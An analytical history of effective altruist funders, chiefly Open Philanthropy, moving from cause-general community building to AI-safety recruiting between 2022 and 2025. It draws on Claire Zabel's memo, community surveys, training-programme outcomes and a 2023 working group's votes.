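# The shift from cause-general to AI-focused capacity building in effective altruist funding, 2022 to 2025

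## Community building and its funders at the start of 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. They group the world's problems into broad cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare and the risks from advanced AI. Much of the movement's effort goes into capacity building, which means increasing the people, skills and organisations available for a goal instead of pursuing the goal directly. Community building is capacity building for the movement as a whole, and field-building is capacity building for one field, such as AI safety.

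For years EA funders paid mainly for cause-general community building, programmes that could serve many causes. Organisers taught people how to compare causes and left the choice to them, a strategy now called principles-first. Cause-first recruiting instead starts with a chosen cause and looks for people to work on it. Between 2022 and 2025 the largest EA-aligned funder, Open Philanthropy, and the best-known career adviser, 80,000 Hours, moved much of their effort from general community building to recruiting and training people for AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and supports its local groups, kept the general approach. Critics object that the move abandons the impartial choice between causes and gives up option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

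### From first contact to a changed career

On a hiring page from early 2022, Open Philanthropy cited survey-based estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide would describe themselves as significantly engaged with EA, and said the number should be far larger.

Organisers described how people become involved in EA as a funnel, a metaphor from sales. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *The funnel model*, people move from an audience that has just heard of EA to followers, participants, contributors and finally a core who work on it full-time. Each programme serves one of these steps. A newsletter and local groups reach people near the top, smaller regional conferences turn followers into participants, and the larger EA Global conferences turn participants into contributors.

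Students in 2021 usually came to effective altruism through a university group. The group offered an introductory "fellowship", which CEA described as a reading and discussion course of about eight weeks. CEA also ran the course online, and reported in *CEA grew a lot in the past year* (2021) that over 1,000 people had used its virtual programmes in twelve months. Students who wanted more could take an in-depth course, go on a retreat or help to run the group. At conferences they met people working on the problems they had read about, some of whom became their mentors or employers. Advisers then helped them turn their interest into a career plan.

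CEA wanted the route to end in a "significant action", either a change of career or a pledge to give away 10% of one's income. In *CEA's plans for 2021* (2020), it said it concentrated on students because they have free time, flexible plans and an openness to new ideas. It acknowledged that students take years to achieve anything and that their values may drift in the meantime. Organisers accepted that most people leave before the end. The guide *A model of an EA group*, on the EA Funds site, advises them that getting a few people all the way through matters more than getting everyone to the next stage.

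A course or conference does most of its good years later, through the work and donations of the few participants who stay involved. How much good it does depends on the causes they choose. A funder who thinks one cause is far more important than the others will therefore judge community building largely by how many people it brings to that cause.

### The organisations

CEA planned to spend $5.6 million to $6.3 million in 2021. The largest programme items were events, at about $1.3 million, and grants to pay local group organisers, at $1.3 million to $1.7 million. CEA ruled out career advice, research and cause-specific community building. It said it would be "relatively agnostic" about which careers people chose, so long as they understood the ideas. It said it wanted more highly engaged people in order to improve the chance of surviving this century and to sharply reduce present suffering.

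80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, offered career advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. 80,000 Hours (2021) described its purpose as helping people switch into careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems, and it measured its success by the number of "plan changes" it caused. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported three times as many advice calls in 2022 as in 2020, and growth in core staff from 14 to 25 full-time equivalents over the same two years.

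EA Funds distributed donors' money in smaller grants. Its Long-Term Future Fund supported people and projects aiming to improve the long-term future, for instance by reducing risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Its Infrastructure Fund supported work to grow or improve the EA community, and its managers tried to balance different worldviews overall. In the Infrastructure Fund's report for May to August 2021, Max Daniel, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues listed 42 grants worth $1.7 million. These included $120,000 for the first paid employee of a network of management consultants and $50,450 for a summer research programme on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The managers also decided to assess all applications from local groups themselves, whether the group focused on EA, animals or existential risk, because they thought experience with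 groups carried over between subjects.

Open Philanthropy backed all of these. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures, which has no employees of its own, usually pays them. The sums were far larger than any others in the movement. Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021, according to its review of that year, and had announced $300 million in support for charities that GiveWell recommends.

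### Two teams for community growth

Open Philanthropy divided its grants into two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing covered the health and welfare of people and animals alive now or in the near future. Longtermism, named for the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, covered work to make a very long and good future more likely. Open Philanthropy planned for each portfolio to have its own team for growing the EA community, but only the longtermist team was running at the start of 2022.

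Claire Zabel had led that team since early 2019. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), she reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, with more than $65 million already committed by March 2022. Four people handled all of these commitments. The team later took the name Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which refers to risks of worldwide harm, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems beyond human control.

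In early 2022, Open Philanthropy advertised for someone to start the team for global health and wellbeing, with at least $10 million to give in the first year. It explained that the existing team judged grants "through the lens of longtermism" and so passed over good projects of other kinds. The two teams would work independently but could share the cost of grants they both thought worthwhile. In July 2022, a post by Zachary Robinson named James Snowden as the new team's first programme officer.

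That left the longtermist team as a leading funder of programmes that served every cause. It counted CEA and 80,000 Hours among its established grantees. In February 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CEA $7.5 million in general support, more than CEA's planned budget for the year, and listed the grant under its work to grow the community of people who research "humanity's long-run future". It later gave CEA a further $26 million. According to a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, 80,000 Hours had received over $9.8 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.1 million from EA Funds by July 2022.

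Some of the EA Funds money came from Open Philanthropy as well. The Infrastructure Fund was on course to grant more than $5 million in 2021, but its donors had contributed only $1.4 million by November, and Daniel and colleagues expected grants from large funders to cover the difference. Open Philanthropy awarded the Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund $7.8 million over two years, and also categorized this funding as growing the community of people working to improve the long-run future.

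The funder of much of the period's "general" work therefore valued it chiefly for its expected effect on existential risk. The team said on its hiring page that it shared the goals of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers for AI and pandemics but worked "at one level of indirection", by finding people to work on those problems. It also had a reason to act quickly, because growing the relevant fields early was worth much more than growing them late if timelines were short, meaning that transformative technology might arrive soon. The main technology in question was transformative AI, which would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

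CEA's staff may not have shared this motive. Zabel noted that her team sometimes backed projects for different reasons from those of the people running them. The money did not turn CEA's courses into courses on AI, but it made the general programmes dependent on a funder that supported them because it predicted that teaching people to compare causes would lead enough of them to work on existential risk. If that prediction failed, or if a more direct method worked better, the team would have its own reason to spend differently.

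### The 2021 call for outreach projects

The clearest evidence of the team's thinking just before the shift is its July 2021 call for proposals, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*. Open Philanthropy asked for projects that would grow "the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future". It wanted programmes for promising people aged 15 to 25, and books, podcasts, videos and online courses that would bring the ideas to large audiences. It invited proposals with annual budgets in the millions of dollars.

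The call offered funding for both principles-first and cause-first projects. Its five hypothetical examples of youth programmes were a summer school on longtermism in Oxford, a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates, a week on effective altruism in Berkeley with a $20,000 scholarship attached, a workshop on reasoning skills, and a university talk about careers in preventing biological catastrophes. The Berkeley week would have introduced EA as a whole, while the AI workshop would have focused on one cause. The team hoped that both kinds of project would lead people towards the same few careers, including AI alignment research.

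It supported the plan with a survey of about 200 people. On average, respondents had first encountered EA or similar ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age to do so. They named EA groups most often when asked what had most increased their expected impact, and on one measure university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the groups' effect.

The survey is decent evidence that student groups had mattered to people the team already valued, but much weaker evidence about what another student group would achieve. Open Philanthropy's advisers had picked the respondents for their potential to do good longtermist work, and most had recently made career changes the team approved of. Students who took the same courses and drifted away, or who went into global health, were largely outside the sample. The survey also could not show whether the general teaching had caused the career changes,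 or whether a course on AI safety would have led the same people to make them sooner.

The call drew 93 applications in its first year, and the team gave out more than $5 million. Open Philanthropy later replaced it with two programmes, one of them for AI.

### What "cause-neutral" can mean

People who argue about this money often appeal to cause neutrality, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Stefan Schubert identified at least four concepts behind the term in *Understanding cause-neutrality*, a 2017 paper for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

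Cause neutrality, in its strict sense, means choosing between causes only by how much good can be done in each. Schubert calls this cause-impartiality. It concerns how someone chooses causes, not how many they choose, so a donor who compares ten causes fairly and gives everything to the best one is fully neutral. Schubert said in a talk on the subject that the whole movement could likewise focus on a single cause and remain neutral. He uses a separate term, cause-divergence, for putting money into several causes at once, as Open Philanthropy does.

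Another kind of neutrality concerns what an audience is told. The leader of an introductory course may present the case for several causes and recommend none, either because the leader is undecided, which Schubert calls cause-agnosticism, or because the leader has a firm view but thinks it better teaching not to share it. The funder may also have a firm view, and pay for the even-handed course because it expects enough students to adopt that view. Not everyone in the movement liked this reticence. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, argued that her organisation could not "appear to have no viewpoints" in order to attract people who distrusted its views.

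The word's third use is for "cause-general" resources, meaning those that can serve many causes. Schubert separates two types. Money and staff with all-purpose skills are "cause-flexible", because they can be moved from one cause to another. Good habits of reasoning, or a good reputation, help several causes at once. He names CEA as the model of a cause-general organisation, and counts recruiting impartial people as a flexible investment, since such people can change their minds. Flexibility comes in degrees. Someone who has spent years learning AI safety may remain open to other causes, but could apply little of that knowledge to them. Flexible resources are most valuable to those who are unsure which cause is best and expect to learn more. The drawback is having to retrain people later, and the resulting delay matters more the more urgent a cause is.

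An organisation can be neutral between causes in its motive but not in its message or in what it teaches. EA Cambridge was a local group of a movement that sets out to choose causes impartially, yet it ran AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Organisers who had compared the causes fairly and put AI first could run that course from a neutral motive, but their message to students would favour AI, and much of what the students learned would be useful only to that cause. In March 2022 Zabel gave the course as an example of work aimed specifically at bringing people into AI safety research. This was one of several kinds of project on which she could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more.

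## 2022 to 2023: the argument for recruiting people on existential risk directly

Claire Zabel, who then led Open Philanthropy's longtermist community team, wrote a memo for retreat attendees in July 2022. She argued that recruiters who already put existential risk first should talk to newcomers about existential risk itself, and spend less time on effective altruism and longtermism. She published the memo with light edits in June 2023 as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023), calling the argument her own hypothesis and not an official position of Open Philanthropy. Her argument still mattered because her team funded much of the general community building that she doubted.

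Zabel used the word "frame" for the ideas a recruiter leads with. The EA frame asks newcomers to use evidence and arithmetic to help others as much as possible, and to accept that the best cause may be one that doesn't move them emotionally. The longtermist frame asks them to care about people in the far future, who are probably the great majority of all people who will ever live. A recruiter who uses both frames gets to AI only at the end. Zabel's alternative starts with the danger that you and the people you love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology. Anyone who believes that has a reason to act, whatever their moral philosophy. EA and longtermism were therefore no longer a "crux", a belief that determines whether someone decides to act.

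### Two essays on a shorter pitch

Two writers had made part of this case earlier in the year, and Zabel cited both. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, thought introductory courses spent too long on moral philosophy. In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, Nanda (2022) reduced the pitch to two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought these claims were enough to support most of what EA asks people to do.

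Nanda offered himself as an example. He doubted total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, and he cared more about people alive now than about people in the distant future. He still worked full-time on AI safety, and he thought these views made almost no difference to what he should do. He also wanted to keep the argument short because both claims already sound strange, and each further strange claim could lose the listener.

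The risks Nanda estimated are enormous on almost any ethical view. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But someone considering a career change must also believe that one more worker would reduce the risk, and would do more good on this problem than elsewhere. Nanda accepted that a reasonable person could agree with both his estimates and still put global poverty or factory farming first.

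The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that longtermists do sometimes act differently from thoughtful people who care only about the next century or so, but rarely in ways that matter in practice. He cited a report by Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, which would give anyone under about 50 a personal stake.

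Alexander had to invent a choice on which the two views would disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is equivalent to saving 100 million lives, and only a donor who also counts future generations has a reason to prefer preventing the war. He thought real choices are seldom so evenly balanced. A one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity is equivalent to saving about 7,000 people alive today, which charities like those GiveWell recommends could do for $30 million. Alexander expected the same sum to reduce existential risk by much more than one in a million, so a donor who ignored the far future would fund that work too. He admitted that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small, so his claim that the two views agree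 rests partly on a guess about how much the money would reduce the risk.

Both essays were about persuading people who might already be open to EA, whereas Zabel hoped to reach people whose motives had little to do with EA.

### Zabel's reasons

Her chief worry was about capable people who never join because they find EA too utilitarian or too philosophical, perhaps without quite noticing, or because they dislike the do-gooder image. She meant people who nod along and then go off to do something they find more exciting, not those who reject EA outright. Her direct evidence was thin, since she wrote only that she sometimes saw hints of this. Her better argument was an analogy with global health and farm animal welfare, where people with no interest in EA produce much of the good. She expected that such people could also do a lot about existential risk.

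Zabel then applied what she called the reversal test to the existing practice. She asked what would happen if most of the movement woke up in 2022 with no memory of how it had grown, and heard for the first time that existential risks might be close. She doubted that they would choose EA and longtermism as the best way to bring in others, since this would mean asking people to accept a demanding philosophy to reach a conclusion that does not need it. She thought they would try to convince people of the danger directly.

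The test, which imagines recruiters starting afresh without their memories, works well against status quo bias, the habit of favouring whatever is already in place. But it also leaves out the evidence that recruiting through EA had worked. Without that evidence, recruiters would have no strong reason to prefer the EA route, but they would also have no evidence yet that appealing to people directly about existential risk would bring in more of them.

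She gave several other reasons her readers might overrate the familiar route. Most had taken it themselves, and people tend to assume that the arguments that convinced them will convince others. They also enjoyed the company of the people it attracted. Some had gained status in EA through their talent for philosophy and might be reluctant to adopt a pitch that relied on it less.

Zabel also worried about honesty. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA first while expecting, with fairly high confidence, that they would end up somewhere more specific. The same problem arises when a funder with a firm view pays for an even-handed course. A group leader could be honest and still teach students to compare causes, by telling them on the first evening that the funder and most of the organisers expect existential risk to rank highest. That would do less to address her related complaint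 that EA can look like an accessible way to be a good person and then turn out to be focused on elites, which leaves people surprised and disappointed. She thought newcomers were less likely to misread a group that called itself an existential risk group.

She also thought that a movement with many causes reliably leads to quarrels. Researchers who study wild animal suffering want to discuss insect sentience freely, while someone working on policy inside the US government needs to look respectable. Some people in global health and animal welfare felt that longtermists were damaging their reputations and taking over shared spaces such as EA Global conferences. Buck Shlegeris had pointed out to her that longtermists were affected too, because it is socially awkward to argue forcefully in a group with several causes that one of them matters far more than the rest.

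Zabel wanted more specialisation and more separation between brands, partly as a courtesy to the other causes. It is less certain that those causes would benefit. They would get clearer identities, but people working on them also used the conferences and groups that her team helped to fund.

Zabel's last reason was that the world had changed. She thought the proposal would have been worth trying ten years earlier, but the case for it would have been much weaker. Since 2012, AI had visibly improved, and more people with strong credentials had explained why it might be dangerous. Covid-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to imagine, and many respected institutions had handled the pandemic badly. She added that Brexit, the Trump presidency and the war in Ukraine may have accustomed people to sudden upheaval.

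When she published the memo in 2023, she added a note that AI progress now seemed a stronger consideration than all the others. If timelines began to seem very short and well-known people started warning about AI, a recruiter who opened with the principles of effective altruism would look out of touch.

### How far she wanted to go

Zabel guessed that "a medium-sized reallocation" away from the EA route would be good to try for a few years. She disagreed with anyone who thought that nobody should recruit for EA as such, and she wanted to keep that route strong because she thought it would continue to appeal to many excellent people.

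She favoured organisations, courses, videos, retreats and one-to-one conversations about existential risk or AI safety, all of which could run alongside existing projects. She called for many experiments in a wide range of styles. She was unsure about building rivals, such as an "Existential Risk Forum", to things that work best when everyone uses the same one.

Zabel also saw that the aims of EA and of existential risk reduction could diverge. For example, the welfare of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals, and the two might be in tension. People who cared only about existential risk would then be less helpful than people who shared EA's values. She thought this possibility was worth watching, but that it did not outweigh her reasons for recruiting more directly.

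### Objections to fixing the pitch

The strongest counterargument she could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had come to it through the existential risk frame alone, while a surprisingly large share of the field had come from EA. In 2023 she noted that this had become less true. She also listed EA's association with popular causes as an advantage, since its success stories in helping the global poor make its concern about AI seem less odd. By 2023 she thought EA's advantage in public image had shrunk a great deal and perhaps disappeared.

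Other readers of the draft wanted people with broad altruistic values to work on transformative technology, an argument that supporters of the general route later developed. Some took the opposite side and asked why Zabel did not go further. They said that "existential risk" is itself an awkward category and that recruiters could simply look for people to work on AI or biology. Zabel agreed that recruiters should do some of that, but she still saw a use for the wider label in teaching background ideas, such as what transformative technology is.

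A commenter named OllieBase, who agreed with most of the memo, asked what would have happened if EA had stopped teaching its principles in the early 2010s. It could have told people only that some charities are extremely effective and that giving to them is a huge opportunity. That would have been enough to send people into the careers recommended at the time, such as earning money to donate, but the movement might have taken much longer to identify transformative technology as a top priority. Nanda had raised the same objection to his own argument. A movement built on "let's fight global poverty" might never have embraced longtermism, and one built on his two claims might miss the next great cause. He accepted the risk because he was writing only about introductory material and wanted newcomers to learn cause neutrality later.

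This objection is serious, though the history does not fit it perfectly. Many people came to AI risk through the rationality community, a network of writers and readers interested in clear reasoning, rather than by comparing charities. Concern about AI would probably have survived without EA's principles, but EA's donors and students would likely have taken it up later.

The objection is also weaker against Zabel's proposal than against a complete switch, because people will still be looking for the next cause as long as some groups keep comparing them. Jelle Donders, another commenter, doubted that people who had only heard the narrower pitch would be as willing to change causes. If existential risk stops being the top priority, someone who joined to reduce it does not have the same reason to leave as someone who joined to do the most good. Donders also feared that groups with less contact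 between causes would become dogmatic.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote a book on longtermism, made the general form of this argument in a reply to Alexander. He wanted recruiters to promote goals rather than means, because the best means change. People told to eat less meat for their health, for example, may switch from beef to chicken, which kills far more animals for the same amount of meat. MacAskill thought recruiting on AI risk could backfire in similar ways. Someone who does not care about future generations might hear how powerful AI could become, decide that the benefits to people alive now outweigh the risk, and try to speed it up. If AI progress slowed, people recruited only on the danger of AI might do nothing in particular afterwards.

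MacAskill also doubted that the direct pitch was more persuasive. He reported that in message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. When the researchers asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last. They had not tested a message about AI itself, and they ran these tests before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the technology familiar. MacAskill suggested promoting both ideas to see which caught on, a proposal close to Zabel's own call for experiments.

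Another commenter, NickLaing, thought few people would devote their lives to a cause without an underlying philosophy. He compared EA to the civil rights movement and to religions, and suggested that someone try starting an existential risk group without drawing on EA's existing members.

By late 2023 some organisations were changing their language. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, listed Zabel's memo and the new name of her team among the signs of a move from longtermism to global catastrophic risks. He mildly opposed the move. He expected it to bring more resources to the main longtermist causes, but to do some harm to the others and to the quality of the community's thinking.

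### How people say they entered the field

Zabel's argument implies the testable prediction that recruiters who start with existential risk will bring in people whom the EA route misses. Surveys of people already in the field can show which routes they took, but they are much less useful for finding people who never entered it.

The invitation-only survey behind Open Philanthropy's call for outreach projects ran from September to November 2020 and had 217 respondents. Eli Rose, who ran it with Zabel, asked how much various influences had increased the good each person could be expected to do. Among 34 named influences, organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit, books and other writing 20 to 30%, and groups and discussion sites 10 to 20%. On a different measure that also counted conversations with particular people, those conversations received about 30%.

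The general programmes, including 80,000 Hours, CEA and the local and university EA groups, were among the influences that scored highly on all of Rose's measures. So were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the works of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote directly about the dangers of advanced AI. Many respondents had been influenced by the argument about AI itself, even though the group's main influences fell between 2015 and 2018, before the period Zabel was writing about. The survey supports Zabel's view that the EA route was not the only one, and also the objection that it had been very productive.

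Open Philanthropy repeated its survey in 2023. Asya Bergal, who works on the same team, reported some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included staff at AI companies and people early in their careers. The survey asked them to name, without a list to choose from, the four things that had most influenced their current path. Of the 329 whose answers Bergal tabulated, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

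| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| SERI MATS (AI safety research training) | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

These numbers are not a fair comparison, although the direct route does much worse in them. Bergal warned that the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the AI programmes at the bottom of the table were new and small. Five people is a good result for a course that had barely begun. The row for university groups also combines groups that taught EA with groups that taught AI safety, which is the distinction that matters most here. Bergal believes that many more people came into AI safety through EA before 2023, and that it is now more common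 for them to encounter AI safety directly.

Of the nine people whose career stories Bergal published with the survey, roughly five came through EA and the rest started from AI or existential risk. Nanda, one of the first group, found EA through a Harry Potter fan fiction at 14 and later spent time with the EA group at Cambridge. In the second group, Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and Adam Kaufman joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard. Bergal chose these people because she thought their work was valuable, so the proportions mean little.

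The 2024 EA Survey covered a different population, about 2,000 people who consider themselves part of the movement. Of these, 17.9% first heard of EA from a personal contact, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. In 2014 and 2015, the share for 80,000 Hours was only 3 to 5%. Asked what had been important for getting involved, with multiple answers allowed, 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours, 45% personal contact and 30.6% an EA group. The survey team classified 1,196 written answers and found that some form of EA outreach had played a part in 55.2% of first encounters with EA.

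80,000 Hours had also advertised the survey to its own audience. When the analysts excluded respondents who came through that advertising, 80,000 Hours' share of first encounters fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and its share of important influences fell from 59.2% to 53.2%, though it remained the most commonly chosen influence. The survey is useful evidence about how people come into EA, but it is not enough to answer Zabel's question, because a software engineer who took an AI safety course, changed jobs and never thought about EA would have had no reason to fill it in.

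### What self-reports leave out

All these surveys rely on people's own accounts of what influenced them. People may remember a conference clearly but misjudge what would have happened without it. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), credits a grant and a fellowship with starting his career, but says he would probably have entered the field anyway. Catherine Brewer, one of Bergal's nine, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Survey answers make it hard to distinguish a programme that creates a career from one that brings it forward by half a year.

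The method of choosing respondents makes this worse. The 2020 survey largely missed people who had drifted away. For the 2023 survey, Bergal's team found some respondents through organisations that do capacity building, and respondents knew that the survey came from a funder of those organisations. The team tried to correct for some of this when it used the data.

A better test would follow applicants who narrowly got into a programme and compare them with those who narrowly missed out. The programmes have many applicants in both groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

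### Results from AI safety training

The largest figures for direct recruitment come from BlueDot Impact, an organisation with seven staff that runs courses on AI safety. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them, about one in seven, had full-time jobs in AI safety.

Most of those people presumably took a course on AI safety because they were already interested in it. 80,000 Hours allowed for this by assuming that the course had made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field. On that assumption, BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 1.4 for every 100 people it reached. The 10% is illustrative rather than measured, and the estimate would be about 20 careers at 2% and about 300 at 30%.

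The raw rate is also uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Field Building Analysis* puts the share of trainees who go on to AI safety careers at 37%, more than twice the rate in BlueDot's totals, but cites no source. A programme that counts only graduates who answer a follow-up survey will report a much higher rate than one that counts everyone who enrolled.

MATS, which places aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, admits people who are much further along. The best evidence for it is what former participants went on to do. Kaufman went through MATS at Redwood Research and stayed on as an employee. Hobbhahn took part in early 2023, developed a research agenda and found colleagues, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". MATS may have been decisive for him, but he arrived with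 a half-finished doctorate in machine learning and a grant for safety research, and he already believed AI was dangerous because of a book he had read years before.

Programmes like these supplied staff to a small field. *Field Building Analysis* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The total covers organisations that work on AI safety, so it misses many academics and others who study the subject elsewhere. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of safety staffing at the AI companies, and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

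Many more people are training for the field than have been joining it. Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes, estimated for 80,000 Hours that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others would train in 2026. Between 2022 and 2025, the field grew by roughly 230 people a year. Even if it grows much faster, many fellows will not find a job in it soon, and an extra recruit may take a post that another good candidate would have filled.

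80,000 Hours replies that the best candidate is often much better than the runner-up, and that some jobs are hard to fill. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified ones for a job helping to run it. If this pattern is common, a recruiter who finds one good organiser or manager may do more for the field than one who finds another ten junior researchers. Zabel's memo covered how to find more people but had little on which people were scarce.

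### Comparing two courses

A funder choosing between a general EA course and an AI safety course would need to know what each costs, how many people it sends into AI safety, how valuable those people are, and what else it achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each course takes 100 people and costs the same, and that five people from the general course and eight from the AI course go into AI safety. If every entrant is equally valuable and nothing else counts, the AI course is the better purchase.

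The general course can still win in two ways. Each of its entrants might be worth more than 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as much as an entrant from the AI course, perhaps because they have better judgement about what to work on. Or its other participants might do enough good elsewhere. Take the value of one AI-course entrant as the unit, call the relative value of a general-course entrant *r*, and let *B* be the extra good that the remaining participants of the general course do, compared with those of the AI course. The general course wins if

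5*r* + *B* > 8.

If its entrants are worth 1.2 units each, they contribute 6 units, and the other 95 participants must contribute more than 2 units in total. A funder who values global health highly might think a few large donors to global health would contribute that much. A funder who thinks AI matters hundreds of times more would put *B* close to zero. Two funders could therefore choose different courses even if they agreed on every enrolment and employment figure.

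The example so far credits each course with everyone who enters the field after taking it. Suppose five of the eight people from the AI course would have entered anyway, since they signed up with that career in mind, but only one of the five from the general course would have. The AI course has then added three people and the general course four, so the general course is better even if each of its entrants contributes slightly less.

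If 10% of the AI course's eight entrants owed their careers to it, the share 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot, the course would account for 0.8 of a career. The general course would account for more if over 16% of its five entrants owed their careers to it. Neither Open Philanthropy's surveys nor BlueDot's totals include that percentage for either kind of course.

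## Late 2022 to mid-2025: how Open Philanthropy moved its grants towards AI

Open Philanthropy moved money towards AI-focused recruiting without waiting for a fair comparison with cause-general recruiting. Its longtermist community team was already turning towards particular causes in November 2022, when the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT changed the conditions for everyone it funded.

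### What FTX and ChatGPT changed

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was one of the best-known people in effective altruism, and his foundation had quickly become a second large funder of longtermist work. FTX went bankrupt, the foundation stopped making grants, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

General and AI organisations both lost money. In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Skoglund and Jona (2023) reported funding gaps in both EA infrastructure and AI safety. The shortage alone therefore can't explain why Open Philanthropy would favour one over the other, but it made Open Philanthropy's preferences matter more, because a group it turned down had fewer other places to apply. New funders did little to restore the balance, since only one of the five grantmaking bodies that started in 2023, Meta Charity Funders, did not focus on longtermism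 or AI. Skoglund and Jona presented their observations as quick impressions based mostly on anecdotal evidence.

The collapse also damaged the EA name, which gave recruiters a new reason to advertise AI safety on its own. This was not the original reason, since Zabel had drafted her memo on recruiting directly for existential risk four months before FTX failed. She pointed to that date when Barnes guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of the move away from longtermist language. She replied that such worries did not explain most of the move for her, but that shorter AI timelines had since moved her considerably further in the same direction.

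After ChatGPT's release, recruiters could talk about advanced AI to people who had used it and had read about its dangers in the news. Both events strengthened a case that the team's leader had already made, and gave others in the movement reasons to listen to it.

### The 2023 working group

In March 2023 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, set up a working group on whether the movement should do less outreach under the EA name and more for its separate causes. He invited the heads of Open Philanthropy's two community-growth teams, Zabel and James Snowden. The other members were Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of CEA, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours, William MacAskill, and another Open Philanthropy employee, who organised the work.

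Members exchanged memos and collected a little evidence on how FTX had affected EA's image among the people EA most wanted to reach. They met only twice, partly because they had trouble finding disagreements that would change what anyone did. At the end, eight people filled in an anonymous survey on the ideas that had come up. Many of these ideas concerned organisations the group had no authority over, and nobody intended the answers as decisions.

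The main question was how far the movement should rebalance its outreach. On the ten-point scale, 0 meant framing all outreach around EA, 5 meant keeping the existing balance, and 10 meant framing all of it around particular causes. Most people answered between 6 and 8, and one answered 3. If the steps on the scale are equal, an answer of 7 is two-fifths of the way from the existing balance to outreach framed entirely by cause, which is close to the "medium-sized reallocation" in Zabel's memo. Several members also worried about going too far and cutting back programmes that had a strong record.

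The survey put other proposals on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree).

| Proposal or statement | Answers from eight people |
|---|---|
| Replace at least one EA Global with a conference on existential risk or AI risk | All agreed (7 to 9, average 7.9) |
| Stop running EA Globals, at least in their current form | All disagreed (1 to 3) |
| Run only conferences on particular causes or questions | 3 agreed (6 to 9), 5 disagreed (1 to 4) |
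| Stop funding EA group organisers | 7 disagreed (1 to 3), 1 neutral |
| Fund promising AI safety community building generously | 7 agreed (7 to 9), 1 neutral |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | All disagreed (0 to 3) |
| Avoid big media campaigns about EA itself for now | 7 agreed (6 to 8), 1 disagreed (4) |
| Take "EA" out of the EA Forum's name | 3 agreed (6 to 8), 5 disagreed (1 to 4) |
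| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk | 5 agreed (6 to 10), 2 disagreed (2 to 4), 1 neutral |
| Much EA outreach understates, in a problematic way, how far existential risk motivates it | 6 agreed (6 to 8), 2 disagreed (both 3) |
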